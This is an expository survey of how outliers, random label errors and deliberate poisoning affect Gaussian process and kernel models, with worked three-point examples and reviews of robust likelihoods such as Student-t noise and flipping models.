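# Poisoned, mislabelled and outlying training data in Gaussian process and kernel models

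## Gaussian processes, kernel machines and the ways training data go wrong

Gaussian processes and kernel machines are closely related methods for learning a function from examples. Both predict the output for a new input by comparing it with the training inputs and weighting their recorded outputs, so errors in those outputs carry over into the predictions. The errors may come from a broken sensor, a careless annotator or somebody who wants the model to fail. Statisticians have studied accidental errors in these models since the 1990s, and computer security researchers began studying deliberate attacks on support vector machines, the best-known kernel classifiers, around 2011. The two groups worked largely separately, with different vocabularies and ideas of what a robust method should achieve.

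### From a kernel to a prediction

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. A standard choice, the squared exponential kernel, is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between the inputs. It equals 1 for identical inputs, 0.61 for inputs one unit apart and 0.14 for inputs two units apart. Dividing d by a constant, the length-scale, adjusts the distance over which one example influences another.

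A Gaussian process (GP) turns a kernel into a probability distribution over functions. In the chapter *Regression* of their 2006 textbook, Rasmussen and Williams define a GP as a collection of random variables such that any finite number of them are jointly Gaussian. The variables are the values of an unknown function f at different inputs, and the kernel gives their covariances. Nearby inputs have strongly correlated values, which makes the functions smooth.

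Learning also needs a likelihood, the part of the model that describes how recorded values arise from f. The standard regression model takes each recorded value yᵢ to be f(xᵢ) plus independent Gaussian noise with variance s². Conditioning on the data then yields another GP, the posterior. With a prior mean of zero, its mean and variance at a test input x∗ are

μ(x∗) = k∗ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

v(x∗) = k(x∗, x∗) − k∗ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k∗

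Here y lists the n recorded values, K is the n × n table of kernel scores between training inputs, k∗ lists the scores between x∗ and each training input, and I is the identity matrix. Exact formulas are a large part of the method's appeal. In *Robust and Conjugate Gaussian Process Regression*, Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch (2024) observe that practitioners often assume Gaussian noise to get these formulas, even when the assumption is plainly wrong for the data.

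The formula for the mean has a second reading, which matters more for corrupted data. Group the terms as a(x∗) = (K + s²I)⁻¹ k∗, and the prediction becomes a weighted sum of the training values:

μ(x∗) = Σ aᵢ(x∗) yᵢ

Sollich and Williams, in *Understanding Gaussian Process Regression Using the Equivalent Kernel*, start from this form, which makes GP regression a linear smoother. The prediction weights aᵢ depend on the inputs, the kernel and the noise variance, but not on the recorded values, so an absurd value gets the same weight as a sensible one would in its place.

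### One bad value

An example with three training points, at inputs 0, 1 and 2, shows the consequence. The kernel is exp(−d²/2), the noise variance is 0.1, and the prediction is at input 1. The matrix K + s²I then has 1.1 on its diagonal, 0.607 for neighbouring points and 0.135 for the two outer points, while k∗ is (0.607, 1, 0.607). Solving the linear system gives the three training outputs weights of 0.097, 0.802 and 0.097 in the prediction.

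If all three recorded values are 1, the prediction is 0.996, a little under 1 because the prior pulls it towards zero. If someone drops a decimal point and records one of the values as 100 instead of 1.00, the prediction jumps to 80.4. A recorded value of one million would give about 802,000. Altamirano and colleagues show that, in general, the influence of one bad value on a standard GP posterior grows without bound as the value moves away from the truth.

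The posterior variance does not reflect the error, because its formula does not include y. It is 0.080 in both cases, so the predictions of 0.996 and 80.4 have the same standard deviation, 0.28. The error also affects predictions at other inputs. At input 0, where the recorded value is still correct, the prediction rises from 0.92 to 10.6. Weights can also be negative, in which case an upward error at one input lowers the prediction at another. For example, the value at input 2 has a weight of −0.036 in the prediction at input 0.

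More training data reduce the effect of a single wrong value on a prediction but don't remove it. For large, evenly spread training sets, Sollich and Williams approximate the weights on the training values by a smooth curve divided by the number of points per unit of input space, so each value's weight shrinks as the data get denser. In one of their examples, with 100 points per unit and a length-scale of about 0.06, the approximate weight of a value recorded at the test input is about 0.16. An error of 1,000 in that value would move the prediction by about 160.

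Kernel ridge regression arrives at the same weights with no probabilities in it. It picks the function that minimises

(1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖²

where the norm ‖f‖ is larger for rougher functions and λ sets how heavily roughness counts. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, derive the solution k∗ᵀ (K + nλI)⁻¹ y and show that it equals the GP posterior mean when λ = s²/n, which is 0.033 in the three-point example. The squared error makes the sensitivity easy to understand. Missing a value by 99 costs 9,801 before averaging, and the cheapest remedy is to bend the whole curve towards the bad point. The equivalence is useful too: with the settings fixed, whatever corrupts a kernel ridge prediction corrupts the matching GP mean by the same amount.

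In practice the settings are seldom fixed in advance. Users usually choose the hyperparameters, such as the length-scale and the noise variance, by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability density that the model assigns to the recorded values:

log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y − ½ log|K + s²I| − (n/2) log 2π

Unlike the variance, this quantity changes greatly when the bad value is included, falling in the example from −3.3 to about −9,700. If the user refits the noise variance alone, it rises from 0.1 to roughly 3,300, and the prediction at input 1 drops to 0.03. With that much assumed noise, the two correct values have almost no influence, and the prediction returns close to the prior mean of zero. One corrupted value can therefore distort predictions both by entering the weighted sum and by changing the weights.

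The fitted length-scale can change as well as the noise variance. Rasmussen and Williams fitted one clean dataset, generated with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, after fixing the length-scale at a wrong value. When it was too short, the fitted noise was 0.00005 and the curve followed all the scatter as if it were real variation. When it was too long, the fitted noise was 0.89. An outlier can likewise be fitted as real variation or as noise.

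### Classes instead of numbers

Class labels need a different likelihood. In GP classification the function f is latent, meaning its values are not observed directly, and a link function turns them into probabilities. Williams and Barber (1998), in *Bayesian Classification With Gaussian Processes*, put a GP prior on f and used the logistic link σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), which maps large positive values to probabilities near 1 and large negative values to probabilities near 0. The posterior is then no longer Gaussian, so the exact formulas no longer apply. Williams and Barber used the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on its peak. A later method, expectation propagation, fits the Gaussian differently. The probability of a class at x∗ is the average of σ over this approximate Gaussian, and the classifier usually picks the more probable class.

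The support vector machine (SVM) skips the probabilities. It codes the classes as +1 and −1 and charges each training example a loss of max(0, 1 − yᵢf(xᵢ)), which vanishes once the example lies on the correct side of the boundary with a margin to spare. The dual form of the training problem is the one that shows the role of individual examples. In the version without an offset term, which Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, use, training chooses coefficients αᵢ between 0 and a constant C so as to minimise

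−Σ αᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ yᵢ yⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

and the predicted class is the sign of Σ yᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x∗). Examples with αᵢ = 0 drop out of the sum. Those that remain are the support vectors.

A wrong label has a more complicated effect here than a wrong value in regression. The cap C limits how much any one example can contribute, and a label can only be +1 or −1, so no single term can produce anything like the jump to 80.4. But the coefficients αᵢ depend on the labels, and flipping one label can change all of them. Finding the effect of a flip generally requires solving the training problem again.

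The neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes how a very wide neural network trains. Sabanayagam and colleagues use the fact that such a network, when trained with the loss above and a penalty on its last-layer weights, is equivalent to an SVM with this kernel. Results about corrupted labels in SVMs therefore also apply to wide networks trained this way.

### Four kinds of corruption

A prediction f(x∗; D) depends on the test input x∗ and the training set D. Evasion changes only x∗, whereas outliers, label noise and poisoning replace D with another training set D′ and leave x∗ unchanged.

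An outlier is a recorded value far from what the model predicts. Altamirano and colleagues list faulty measurements, broken sensors, extreme weather, stock market sell-offs and genetic mutations among the causes. The formulas above treat a false reading from a broken sensor the same way as an extreme reading taken in a hurricane, even though the hurricane reading may be accurate and only the assumption of Gaussian noise wrong.

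Label noise means wrong class labels that arise at random. In *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise*, Frénay and Kabán (2014) classify it by what the probability of an error depends on. Symmetric noise affects every example with the same probability. With class-dependent noise, the probability varies with the true class, as when annotators miss a rare disease more often than they diagnose it wrongly. With input-dependent noise, it also varies with the features, so errors can be concentrated near the boundary between two classes, as is common. Errors can come from insufficient information, disagreement between experts and encoding mistakes. Frénay and Kabán cite estimates that about five per cent of entries in real databases contain encoding errors. They report that label noise can lower accuracy and, in SVMs, increase the number of support vectors. They also acknowledge that nobody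 yet knew which type of noise was the most realistic. Few datasets came with their mislabelled examples identified, and most experiments introduced the errors artificially.

Poisoning is deliberate corruption of the training data. The attacker may add new points, alter the inputs of existing ones or flip labels. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) single out two restricted forms in their survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded*. In label flipping, the attacker changes only the labels. Clean-label poisoning is for cases where someone checks the labels, so the attacker changes only the inputs, and so slightly that each label still looks right.

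Evasion is an attack on a finished model at test time. Patanè, Blaas and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes*, describe it for GPs by asking whether any input in a small region around x∗ would change the decision, with the training data fixed. Backdoor attacks change both the training data and the test input. The attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later presents inputs that contain it, as Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) explain in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*.

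The three-point example shows how unlike one another the changes to D can be, even when each touches a single point.

| Change to the training data | Prediction at input 1 | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|
| None (values 1, 1, 1) | 0.996 | 0.080 |
| Middle value recorded as 100 | 80.4 | 0.080 |
| Extra point at input 1 with value 100 | 45.1 | 0.044 |
| Middle input moved from 1 to 10 | 0.982 | 0.404 |
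| Middle value flipped from 1 to −1 | −0.607 | 0.080 |

Adding a false point is perhaps the most awkward of these changes. All the genuine data are still there, but the prediction is wrong by a factor of 45, and the reported variance has gone down because the false point enters the formula as one more observation. Moving an input, by contrast, barely shifts the prediction, since the other two points agree, and the move shows up in the variance.

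Evasion, in which an attacker chooses the test inputs but cannot change the training data, has a bounded effect on the same model. With the clean values fixed at 1, 1 and 1, the predicted mean stays between 0 and 0.996 at every input, whereas an attacker who can edit one training value can move it without limit. A guarantee against changed inputs therefore does not cover changed data. Evasion can still do harm, because a classifier's decision can change within a small range.

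### Accident, intent and target

The formulas depend only on D′, so they are the same whether corruption is accidental or deliberate, but the expected damage differs. Suppose the three values are class labels, all +1, and the class at input 1 is the sign of the weighted sum. Flipping one label at random changes the predicted class one time in three, since only the middle label has enough weight to change the sign. An attacker who knows the data flips that label and succeeds every time. The gap can persist on realistic problems. Cinà and colleagues cite work on SVMs in which random flips did far less damage than the most harmful choice of flips.

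A statistician typically writes down a probability model for the errors and aims for good predictions on average, or aims to bound the effect of any single observation. A security researcher instead sets a budget, which limits how much of the data the attacker can change, and looks for the worst D′ within it. For label flipping, the budget usually lets the attacker change at most a fraction ε of the m labels. Finding the worst case is hard because testing each candidate D′ requires retraining the model. Ideally, the defender has a certificate, which is a proof that no corruption within the budget can change a given prediction.

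How close a real attacker comes to the worst case also depends on what the attacker knows. In what Cinà and colleagues call the white-box setting, the attacker knows everything about the target system, including the training data and the learning algorithm. An attacker with less access can collect similar data, train a substitute model, design the poison against that model and hope that it also works on the target.

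The distinction between accident and attack is less sharp than these definitions suggest. A drifting sensor can record a hundred neighbouring values that are all wrong in the same direction. Neighbouring values mostly enter a kernel prediction with weights of the same sign, so their errors add up, whereas scattered errors would partly cancel. A method designed for isolated outliers may therefore handle these errors badly, even though they are accidental.

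Deliberate attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack is meant to make the model worse across a wide range of inputs, until legitimate users can no longer rely on it. A targeted attack is meant to change the prediction for particular inputs and leave the rest intact, which makes it harder to notice. Goldblum and colleagues give the example of an attack on speech recognition that changes how the system recognises one digit spoken by one person. Kernel models with a short length-scale are susceptible to this kind of local damage, since a corrupted point has little effect on predictions far away. With a long length-scale, each bad point affects predictions over a wider region, but more good points can offset its effect.

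These problems matter in practice because much training data is not collected under careful laboratory conditions. Organisations buy labels from crowds of annotators, update recommendation systems from user ratings and pool readings from strangers' phones. Goldblum and colleagues describe attacks on recommendation systems and on pooled phone readings. They also describe how an attacker could defeat SpamBayes, an email filter that learns from its users' mail, by sending spam full of words from legitimate messages. After training on this spam, the filter would begin to classify legitimate mail as spam. In 2016 Microsoft's chatbot Tay, built to learn from conversation, picked up offensive statements from the people who talked to it. Cinà and colleagues report a direct case of label corruption, in which extremists submitted wrongly tagged photographs to distort Google's image search.

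In a 2024 demonstration, Carlini and colleagues showed that 60 US dollars would have been enough to poison several widely used datasets collected from the web. Sabanayagam and colleagues cite this result as evidence that such attacks are practical. None of these cases involved a Gaussian process, but they show that outsiders can often write to the training set, and in the three-point example a single entry was enough to do harm.

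## Outliers in regression, 1997 to 2011

The earliest remedy for bad values in GP regression changed the assumed noise distribution. With a Gaussian noise variance of 0.1, an error of 99 is about 313 standard deviations from zero, so the fitted curve bends a long way to reduce it. A heavier-tailed distribution gives large errors a small but realistic probability, so the curve can stay close to the other points.

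Neal (1997), in *Monte Carlo Implementation of Gaussian Process Models for Bayesian Regression and Classification*, modelled the noise with a Student-t distribution. Its density resembles a Gaussian in the middle but falls off more slowly, and it approaches a Gaussian as its degrees of freedom, ν, increase. Neal generated 100 points around a smooth curve. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 for most points, but each point had a 5 per cent chance of being an outlier with a noise standard deviation of 1.0. He fitted the data with Gaussian noise and again with Student-t noise with ν = 4. The Student-t model gave a curve closer to the true function, even though the real noise was a mixture of two Gaussians. Neal judged this from a plot of a single dataset and gave no error figures.

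### Why heavy tails help

The benefit can be derived from the peak of the posterior, the most probable curve given the data. Up to a constant, the log posterior density of the function values f at the training inputs is −½ fᵀK⁻¹f + Σ log p(yᵢ | fᵢ). Setting its derivative to zero gives

f(x∗) = Σ k(x∗, xᵢ) g(rᵢ)

where rᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ) is the residual of point i and g is the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to f. Each point pulls the curve towards its recorded value with strength g(rᵢ), and the kernel spreads that pull to other inputs.

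For Gaussian noise with variance s², the pull is r/s², which grows in proportion to the error. The Student-t density with scale s is proportional to (1 + r²/(νs²)) raised to the power −(ν+1)/2, so its pull is

g(r) = (ν+1) r / (νs² + r²)

With ν = 4 and s = 1, the Student-t pull rises to a maximum of 1.25 at r = 2, then falls to 0.48 at r = 10 and 0.05 at r = 100. The Gaussian pull is 10 at r = 10 and 100 at r = 100.

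Neal's implementation uses the fact that Student-t noise is equivalent to Gaussian noise in which every point has its own variance, drawn from an inverse gamma distribution. Given a residual r, the average of one over that variance is (ν+1)/(νs² + r²), the same factor that multiplies r in the pull. A point with a residual of 10 is therefore treated as if its noise variance were 20.8 instead of 1. The model can give less weight to one point without giving less weight to them all, whereas a standard GP has a single noise variance for every point.

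In the previous section's three-point example, the correct values are all 1 and the prediction is at the middle input. The table uses the same kernel, sets s² = 0.1 and ν = 4, and varies the value recorded there.

| Middle recorded value | Prediction, Gaussian noise | Prediction at posterior peak, Student-t noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.82 |
| 3.2 | 2.76 | 2.56 |
| 10 | 8.21 | 1.22 |
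| 100 | 80.4 | 1.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 802,000 | 0.997 |

The dropped decimal point is now nearly harmless, and a value of one million has practically no effect. The improvement is much smaller for smaller errors, and a recorded value of 2 does slightly more damage than under Gaussian noise. The worst possible value is about 3.2, where the residual's pull is greatest. Accidental errors will rarely produce that value, but somebody who knew the model and wanted to shift the prediction would choose it.

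Statisticians developed the theory behind this behaviour well before anyone applied it to Gaussian processes. Jylänki, Vanhatalo and Vehtari (2011), in *Robust Gaussian Process Regression with a Student-t Likelihood*, trace it to de Finetti in 1961 and to a formal definition by O'Hagan in 1979. O'Hagan called a noise model outlier-prone if the posterior with an extra observation tends to the posterior without it as that observation goes to infinity. He showed that the Student-t distribution has this property and the Gaussian does not. With Student-t noise, a model can disregard m bad values if the dataset has at least 2m values. Jylänki and colleagues point out that in GP regression this condition applies locally, so rejecting m bad values near an input takes about 2m observations in its neighbourhood, whose size depends on the length-scale. Even a dataset of thousands of points may have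 only three or four near a given input.

### The price of rejecting outliers

With Student-t noise, the posterior mean and variance have no exact formulas. A harder problem is that the posterior can have several peaks. A GP posterior has a single peak if the likelihood is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm curves downwards everywhere. The logarithm of the Student-t density curves downwards only for residuals smaller than s√ν, the size at which an observation pulls hardest on the fit, and it curves upwards for larger ones.

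Jylänki and colleagues consider two conflicting observations in a region with no others. Either could be the outlier. If the length-scale is short, the rest of the data do not determine which one is, and the posterior has one peak near each observation. This ambiguity is real, so a method should report it.

Any noise model that ignores distant outliers will face this difficulty. A log-concave likelihood corresponds to a convex loss, whose slope never decreases as the residual grows. This slope is a point's pull on the fitted curve, so the pull can level off but cannot return to zero. Laplace noise, whose density falls off as exp(−|r|/b) with scale b, is the limiting case, because its pull is 1/b for every residual. *Robust Regression with online Gaussian Processes* (Csató, 2003) used Laplace noise for GP regression. It keeps the posterior to one peak, but a value of one million pulls exactly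 as hard as a value slightly above the curve.

Most of the research up to 2011 was on approximating the Student-t posterior. The reference method was Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which Neal had used. It draws a long series of random samples from the posterior and is accurate if it runs for long enough. The faster methods all replace the posterior with a Gaussian, but they differ in which Gaussian they use.

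In *Gaussian process regression with Student-t likelihood*, Vanhatalo, Jylänki and Vehtari (2009) adapted the Laplace approximation to Student-t noise. This approximation, which is unrelated to Laplace noise, fits a Gaussian at the posterior peak and sets its width from the curvature there. They compared it with a factorising variational approximation, which finds the closest Gaussian while assuming that the curve and the individual noise variances are independent. The Laplace approximation predicted slightly better and took less computation. The variational method tended to understate the uncertainty because it assumed independence.

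The curvature also changes how outliers affect the posterior variance. In a standard GP, every observation lowers this variance, whatever its value. With Student-t noise and the Laplace approximation, only points with residuals below s√ν lower it. Points further out raise it, making nearby predictions less certain. This effect is strongest at a residual of s√(3ν), or about 3.5 for ν = 4 and s = 1, and almost disappears for very distant points.

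Expectation propagation (EP) replaces each point's likelihood with a Gaussian factor and adjusts the factors repeatedly, until the mean and variance at each point match those obtained with that point's true likelihood. For an outlier, the matching factor may need a negative inverse variance because it has to widen the posterior. Jylänki and colleagues show that two conflicting outliers can then make the updates overshoot and oscillate without converging. In one of their examples this happened at the hyperparameter values that fitted the data best, so a user could not simply avoid those values. They took smaller steps and, where those failed, switched to a slower algorithm that reliably converges.

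On the example with two clear posterior peaks, the Laplace and variational approximations were narrowly concentrated on one peak, while standard EP gave a very wide Gaussian covering both. Jylänki and colleagues describe the choice as between false certainty and false uncertainty, and prefer false uncertainty. That seems right for most safety purposes, though the best guess from a wide Gaussian centred between two candidate values may match neither.

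They also compared the methods on four datasets: simulated data with 10 outliers among 100 points, Boston house prices, and two sets of concrete measurements. Student-t noise gave better predictive densities than Gaussian noise on all four, whichever approximation they used. Mean absolute error improved clearly on three. On the fourth, concrete quality, only EP with ν fixed at 4 did better than the Gaussian model, and they suspected that the noise there varied with the inputs.

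Computing time varied far more than accuracy. Relative to the Laplace approximation with ν = 4, the average time was 0.07 for the Gaussian model, 0.8 for EP with ν = 4, 15 for the factorising variational method with ν = 4, and 280 for MCMC. Estimating ν from the data raised EP's time to 7, because smaller values of ν produced more posteriors on which the fast updates failed. The estimates of ν also depended on where the optimisation started. Jylänki and colleagues recommend ν = 4 as a default, which allows for outliers but still gives the noise a finite variance. With that default, EP takes roughly ten times as long as a standard GP.

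### Mixtures and noise that varies with the input

Another approach models outliers explicitly. In *Approximate Inference for Robust Gaussian Process Regression*, Kuss, Pfingsten and colleagues (2005) assumed that all observations have Gaussian noise, with a large variance for a fraction π of them and a small variance for the rest. A hidden indicator records which group each point belongs to, so the fitted model also gives the probability that each point is an outlier, and analysts can inspect the suspected outliers. The method in *Robust Bayesian Optimization with Student-t Likelihood* (2017) goes further by deleting suspected outliers, found with a Student-t fit, and refitting the remaining points with Gaussian noise.

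With N points there are 2ᴺ ways to set the indicators, and the exact posterior is a mixture of that many Gaussians. Even 25 points give more than 33 million, so this model also needs approximation. It protects less well than Student-t noise against extreme values. For very large residuals the wide Gaussian accounts for almost all of the density, and the pull becomes r divided by the outlier variance. The pull then grows more slowly than it does for small residuals, but still without limit.

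Kuss and colleagues tested the mixture on ten datasets of 25 points, each with five outliers. The mixture clearly outperformed the standard GP, as expected, because the data came from exactly the noise model that the mixture assumes. The standard GP sometimes treated all the variation in the data as noise and predicted zero everywhere. Refitting the noise variance causes the same failure in the three-point example.

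Kuss and colleagues' results on the Boston housing data were less decisive. The root-mean-square error fell from 2.74 for a Gaussian-noise model with optimised hyperparameters to 2.55 for the mixture fitted by EP. But a Gaussian-noise model that averaged over hyperparameters by MCMC achieved well over half of that improvement, with an error of 2.62. Kuss and colleagues warned against crediting the whole improvement to the mixture. They also doubted that the data contained many outliers, because each recorded price is already the median for an area.

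The housing data exposed a weakness in the sampling. The dataset caps prices at 50,000 dollars, and on two of the ten splits the model could treat a few houses at that limit either as ordinary observations or as outliers. Switching between the two requires several indicators to change together, but the sampler, which took about a night per run, changed them one at a time and so rarely switched.

Kuß's doctoral thesis, *Gaussian Process Models for Robust Regression, Classification, and Reinforcement Learning* (2006), extended the comparison to several robust noise models. According to Naish-Guzman and Holden, in *Robust Regression with Twinned Gaussian Processes*, the thesis found that the models performed broadly similarly in many cases. This suggests that having heavy tails matters more than their exact shape.

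All these models also assume that the noise is independent across points and has the same distribution everywhere. Goldberg, Williams and Bishop had already relaxed the second assumption in 1998 by placing a second GP on the logarithm of the noise variance, so the model could learn which regions have noisier measurements. Fitting it meant alternating between sampling the curve and sampling the noise, and each test input needed further sampling, which made predictions slow. The noise at any one input was still Gaussian, so an isolated outlier in a low-noise region remained a problem.

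In 2007, Naish-Guzman and Holden introduced the twinned GP, which combines the two-Gaussian mixture with a second GP that lets the probability of an outlier vary smoothly with the input. If several points in one region look like outliers, that probability rises there and the model gives less weight to their neighbours too. Elsewhere the probability can stay low, so the curve follows the good data closely.

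Naish-Guzman and Holden proposed the twinned GP because outliers often arrive in bursts. Under a mixture with a fixed outlier probability, four bad values close together are far more likely to be a real feature of the curve than four independent outliers. In a small calculation, they placed repeated observations at 5 where the rest of the data implied a value between −2 and 2. The standard mixture, fitted by EP, rejected a single such observation but moved to the bad value once there were two. The twinned GP did not move until there were five.

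Naish-Guzman and Holden found the same pattern in a larger simulated test, which added ten bad training points to 90 good ones with ten inputs each. When the bad points were scattered, the mixture, Laplace noise and the twinned GP all had similar errors. When the bad points formed two tight clusters of five, only the twinned GP, of the three, improved on a standard GP.

The twinned GP switches between only two noise levels, so it cannot represent noise that varies over several orders of magnitude. It also needs enough good data around a cluster of outliers to identify the cluster as odd. In the small example, five consistent false readings were enough for the model to treat them as good data.

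### Bounded influence in kernel machines

Research on kernel machines reached a related result by changing the loss function, with no probability model for the noise. Christmann and Steinwart (2007), in *Consistency and robustness of kernel-based regression in convex risk minimization*, studied functions that minimise

(1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λ‖f‖²

for a general convex loss L. The squared loss gives kernel ridge regression. Their measure of robustness was the influence function, which the statistician Frank Hampel had introduced for simpler estimators. Let P be the distribution of the data and T(P) the function fitted to it. Mix in a tiny fraction ε of data located at a single point z = (x, y), and the influence function is the rate at which the fit changes:

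IF(z) = lim (T((1−ε)P + εδ_z) − T(P)) / ε, as ε → 0

where δ_z puts all its probability on z. If this quantity stays below some limit for every possible z, no single bad observation can have an arbitrarily large effect, at least when it makes up a small enough share of the data.

For smooth losses, Christmann and Steinwart found that only one term of the influence function depends on the bad point z = (x, y), and that this term is a product of two factors. One is the slope of the loss at z, which depends on how far y is from the curve. The other depends on x through the kernel. A bounded kernel, such as the squared exponential, limits the second factor for every x, so whether the influence function is bounded then depends on the slope of the loss. The slope of the squared loss is proportional to the residual, so kernel ridge regression and the matching GP mean have unbounded influence functions.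 The logistic loss for regression is roughly quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones, so its slope is bounded and so is the influence function.

That theorem does not cover two common losses, because they are not twice differentiable everywhere. The Huber loss is quadratic up to a threshold and linear beyond it, and the ε-insensitive loss of support vector regression is zero for residuals below a threshold and grows linearly after that. Christmann and Steinwart covered both with a direct bound on how far the fit can move. Christmann and Van Messem later handled such losses with a modified influence function in *Bouligand Derivatives and Robustness of Support Vector Machines for Regression*. GP researchers eventually applied the same tool to the whole posterior instead of only the fitted curve.

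Christmann and Steinwart simulated 101 points along a straight line, with inputs from −5 to 5 and a noise standard deviation of 1. Fitting with the squared loss and with the ε-insensitive loss gave almost the same curve. After they moved one point to a value of 100 at input −2, the squared-loss curve bent strongly towards it, while the ε-insensitive curve changed far less.

Robustness also depends on whether the kernel is bounded. A linear kernel is unbounded, and adding up to three points at input 100 with value 0 had a large effect on a linear fit, even with the ε-insensitive loss. With the squared exponential kernel, predictions over the original range stayed stable, but at input 100 the added points were the only training data. Christmann and Steinwart conclude that nobody can expect robust predictions where the training set has few or no points, since a single point added there can have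 a big impact if the kernel model is flexible enough.

For losses with bounded slope, their direct bound also covers larger amounts of corruption. If the kernel and the slope of the loss are both at most 1, replacing a fraction ε of the data distribution with anything else moves the prediction at any input by at most 2ε/λ. The simulation used λ = 0.05, so one bad point in about a hundred shifts the curve by at most 0.4. With ten bad points in a hundred, the bound allows a shift of up to 4. The line runs only from −5 to 5, so the bound still holds but no longer rules out a useless prediction.

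More data does not automatically help. Predictions approach the best possible as the dataset grows only if λ shrinks towards zero, and for a fixed fraction of corrupted points the bound then grows without limit. The bound also limits the effect of each bad point separately, so the effects of points that err in the same direction can still add up.

The absolute loss, which corresponds to Laplace noise, shows that the problem is local. Minimising it without the penalty gives the median of the recorded values at each input, and the median is reliable only while most of those values are correct. Suppose that five of 1,000 training points lie near some input, and that λ is small enough for the curve to follow them. Corrupting three of the five is enough to control the prediction there, even though 99.7 per cent of the training data are correct and the slope of the loss is bounded.

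## Random labelling errors in classification, 2008 to 2013

In a two-class problem, a wrong label is either +1 or −1, just like a correct one, so it cannot stand out as an extreme value the way a wrongly recorded number can. The error can be detected only from the label's position, as when a single −1 is surrounded by many +1s. A model of labelling errors therefore has to compare each label with the one expected at that input from the rest of the data.

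Standard GP classifiers make this comparison but give too much weight to strong disagreement. Many of them use the probit link Φ(f), the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian, instead of the logistic link. This is equivalent to adding Gaussian noise of variance 1 to the latent value f and taking the sign of the result as the class. If f is 5, a label of −1 requires noise below −5, which occurs about three times in ten million. Fitting the model therefore tends to shift the latent function towards the label instead of attributing the label to noise.

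A flipping likelihood allows for plain mistakes. The label agrees with the sign of f with probability 1 − e and disagrees with probability e, however large f is:

p(y | f) = 1 − e if y has the same sign as f, and e otherwise

The table shows how much the log-likelihood falls, in nats (units of the natural logarithm), under each of the three likelihoods when a label contradicts the latent value instead of agreeing with it.

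| Latent value contradicted | Probit link | Logistic link | Flipping, e = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 15.1 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 53.2 | 10.0 | 2.9 |

The first two columns use slightly different scales. Liu, Ong and colleagues (2019) show in *Scalable Gaussian Process Classification with Additive Noise for Various Likelihoods* that the probit curve closely matches the logistic one if the noise variance is 2.897 instead of 1. With that variance, the probit loss at a latent value of 5 is 6.4 nats, still more than twice the loss under the flipping model.

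These columns show the same three patterns as regression. At a latent value of 5, the pull of a contradicted label on the latent function is 5.2 for the probit link and keeps growing, as it does for Gaussian noise. For the logistic link it is 0.99 and can never exceed 1, which resembles Laplace noise. The flipping likelihood is flat on either side of zero, so a label that is clearly on the wrong side has no pull. Student-t noise behaves similarly for distant values. Neither likelihood is log-concave, so the posterior can have several peaks in both cases.

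### How sure can the model be that a label is wrong?

Suppose the other training data give class +1 a probability of 0.99 at some input, the recorded label there is −1, and the probability of a flipped label is e = 0.05. Either the true class is +1 and the label is wrong, which has probability 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495, or the true class is −1 and the label is right, which has probability 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095. The probability that the label is wrong is therefore 0.0495/(0.0495 + 0.0095), or about 0.84.

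The probability of a flip depends heavily on both numbers. If the other data give the opposite class a probability of only 0.95, it falls to one half, and at 0.60 it is 0.07. Errors near a class boundary are thus almost impossible to identify one by one. A smaller assumed error rate also lowers the probability of a flip, to only 0.09 with e = 0.001 and the original 0.99.

The classifier also needs a fair number of neighbouring points to reach a confidence of 0.99. In the three-point example, suppose the inputs 0, 1 and 2 have the labels +1, −1 and +1, with the same kernel and e = 0.05. The probabilities of all eight sign patterns of the latent function then have exact formulas. Given only the two outer labels, either of which might be wrong, class +1 has a probability of 0.85 at the middle input. Once the middle label is included, the probability that it is wrong is 0.23, so the classifier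 still predicts −1 there.

### Learning the error rate

In 2008, Kim and Ghahramani showed in *Outlier Robust Gaussian Process Classification* how to learn e from the data, which earlier work by Minka had included as a setting. They distinguish errors near the boundary, where ambiguous cases are hard to label consistently, from errors far away, which come from labelling mistakes or gross errors in measuring the inputs. They call the distant errors outliers. This name has caused some confusion in the literature. Patanè and colleagues cite this model for robustness against outliers and its multi-class successor for robustness against labelling errors, although both deal with wrong labels.

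The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first uses expectation propagation (EP) to fit a Gaussian approximation to the latent function with e held fixed. It then resets e to the average, over the training points, of the probability that the latent value and the label have opposite signs. For example, if that probability is 0.9 for two of 40 points and 0.01 for the others, the new e is about 0.055. The second step also adjusts the other hyperparameters, including a Gaussian noise variance on the latent function that accounts for errors near the boundary. Training takes about as much computation as training a standard GP classifier.

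This alternation finds only a local optimum, so it may return a positive e even when the labels are clean. Kim and Ghahramani therefore also fit a standard classifier with e = 0 and keep the model with the higher approximate marginal likelihood.

Their first test used a circular class boundary in two dimensions, with 40 training points and two flipped labels. The standard classifier misclassified 7.08 per cent of the test points and the flipping model 2.40 per cent, but this was on a single dataset. The second test used New Thyroid, a medical dataset of 215 cases, which they reduced to two classes and split in half at random ten times. They flipped between 0 and 15 per cent of the training labels. The table gives the average test errors in per cent.

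| Labels flipped | SVM | Standard GP | Flipping model | GP model chosen by marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.07 | 3.70 | 4.54 | 3.70 |
| 5% | 5.09 | 4.90 | 5.28 | 4.54 |
| 10% | 6.76 | 7.50 | 6.30 | 6.76 |
| 15% | 8.80 | 8.15 | 6.94 | 6.85 |

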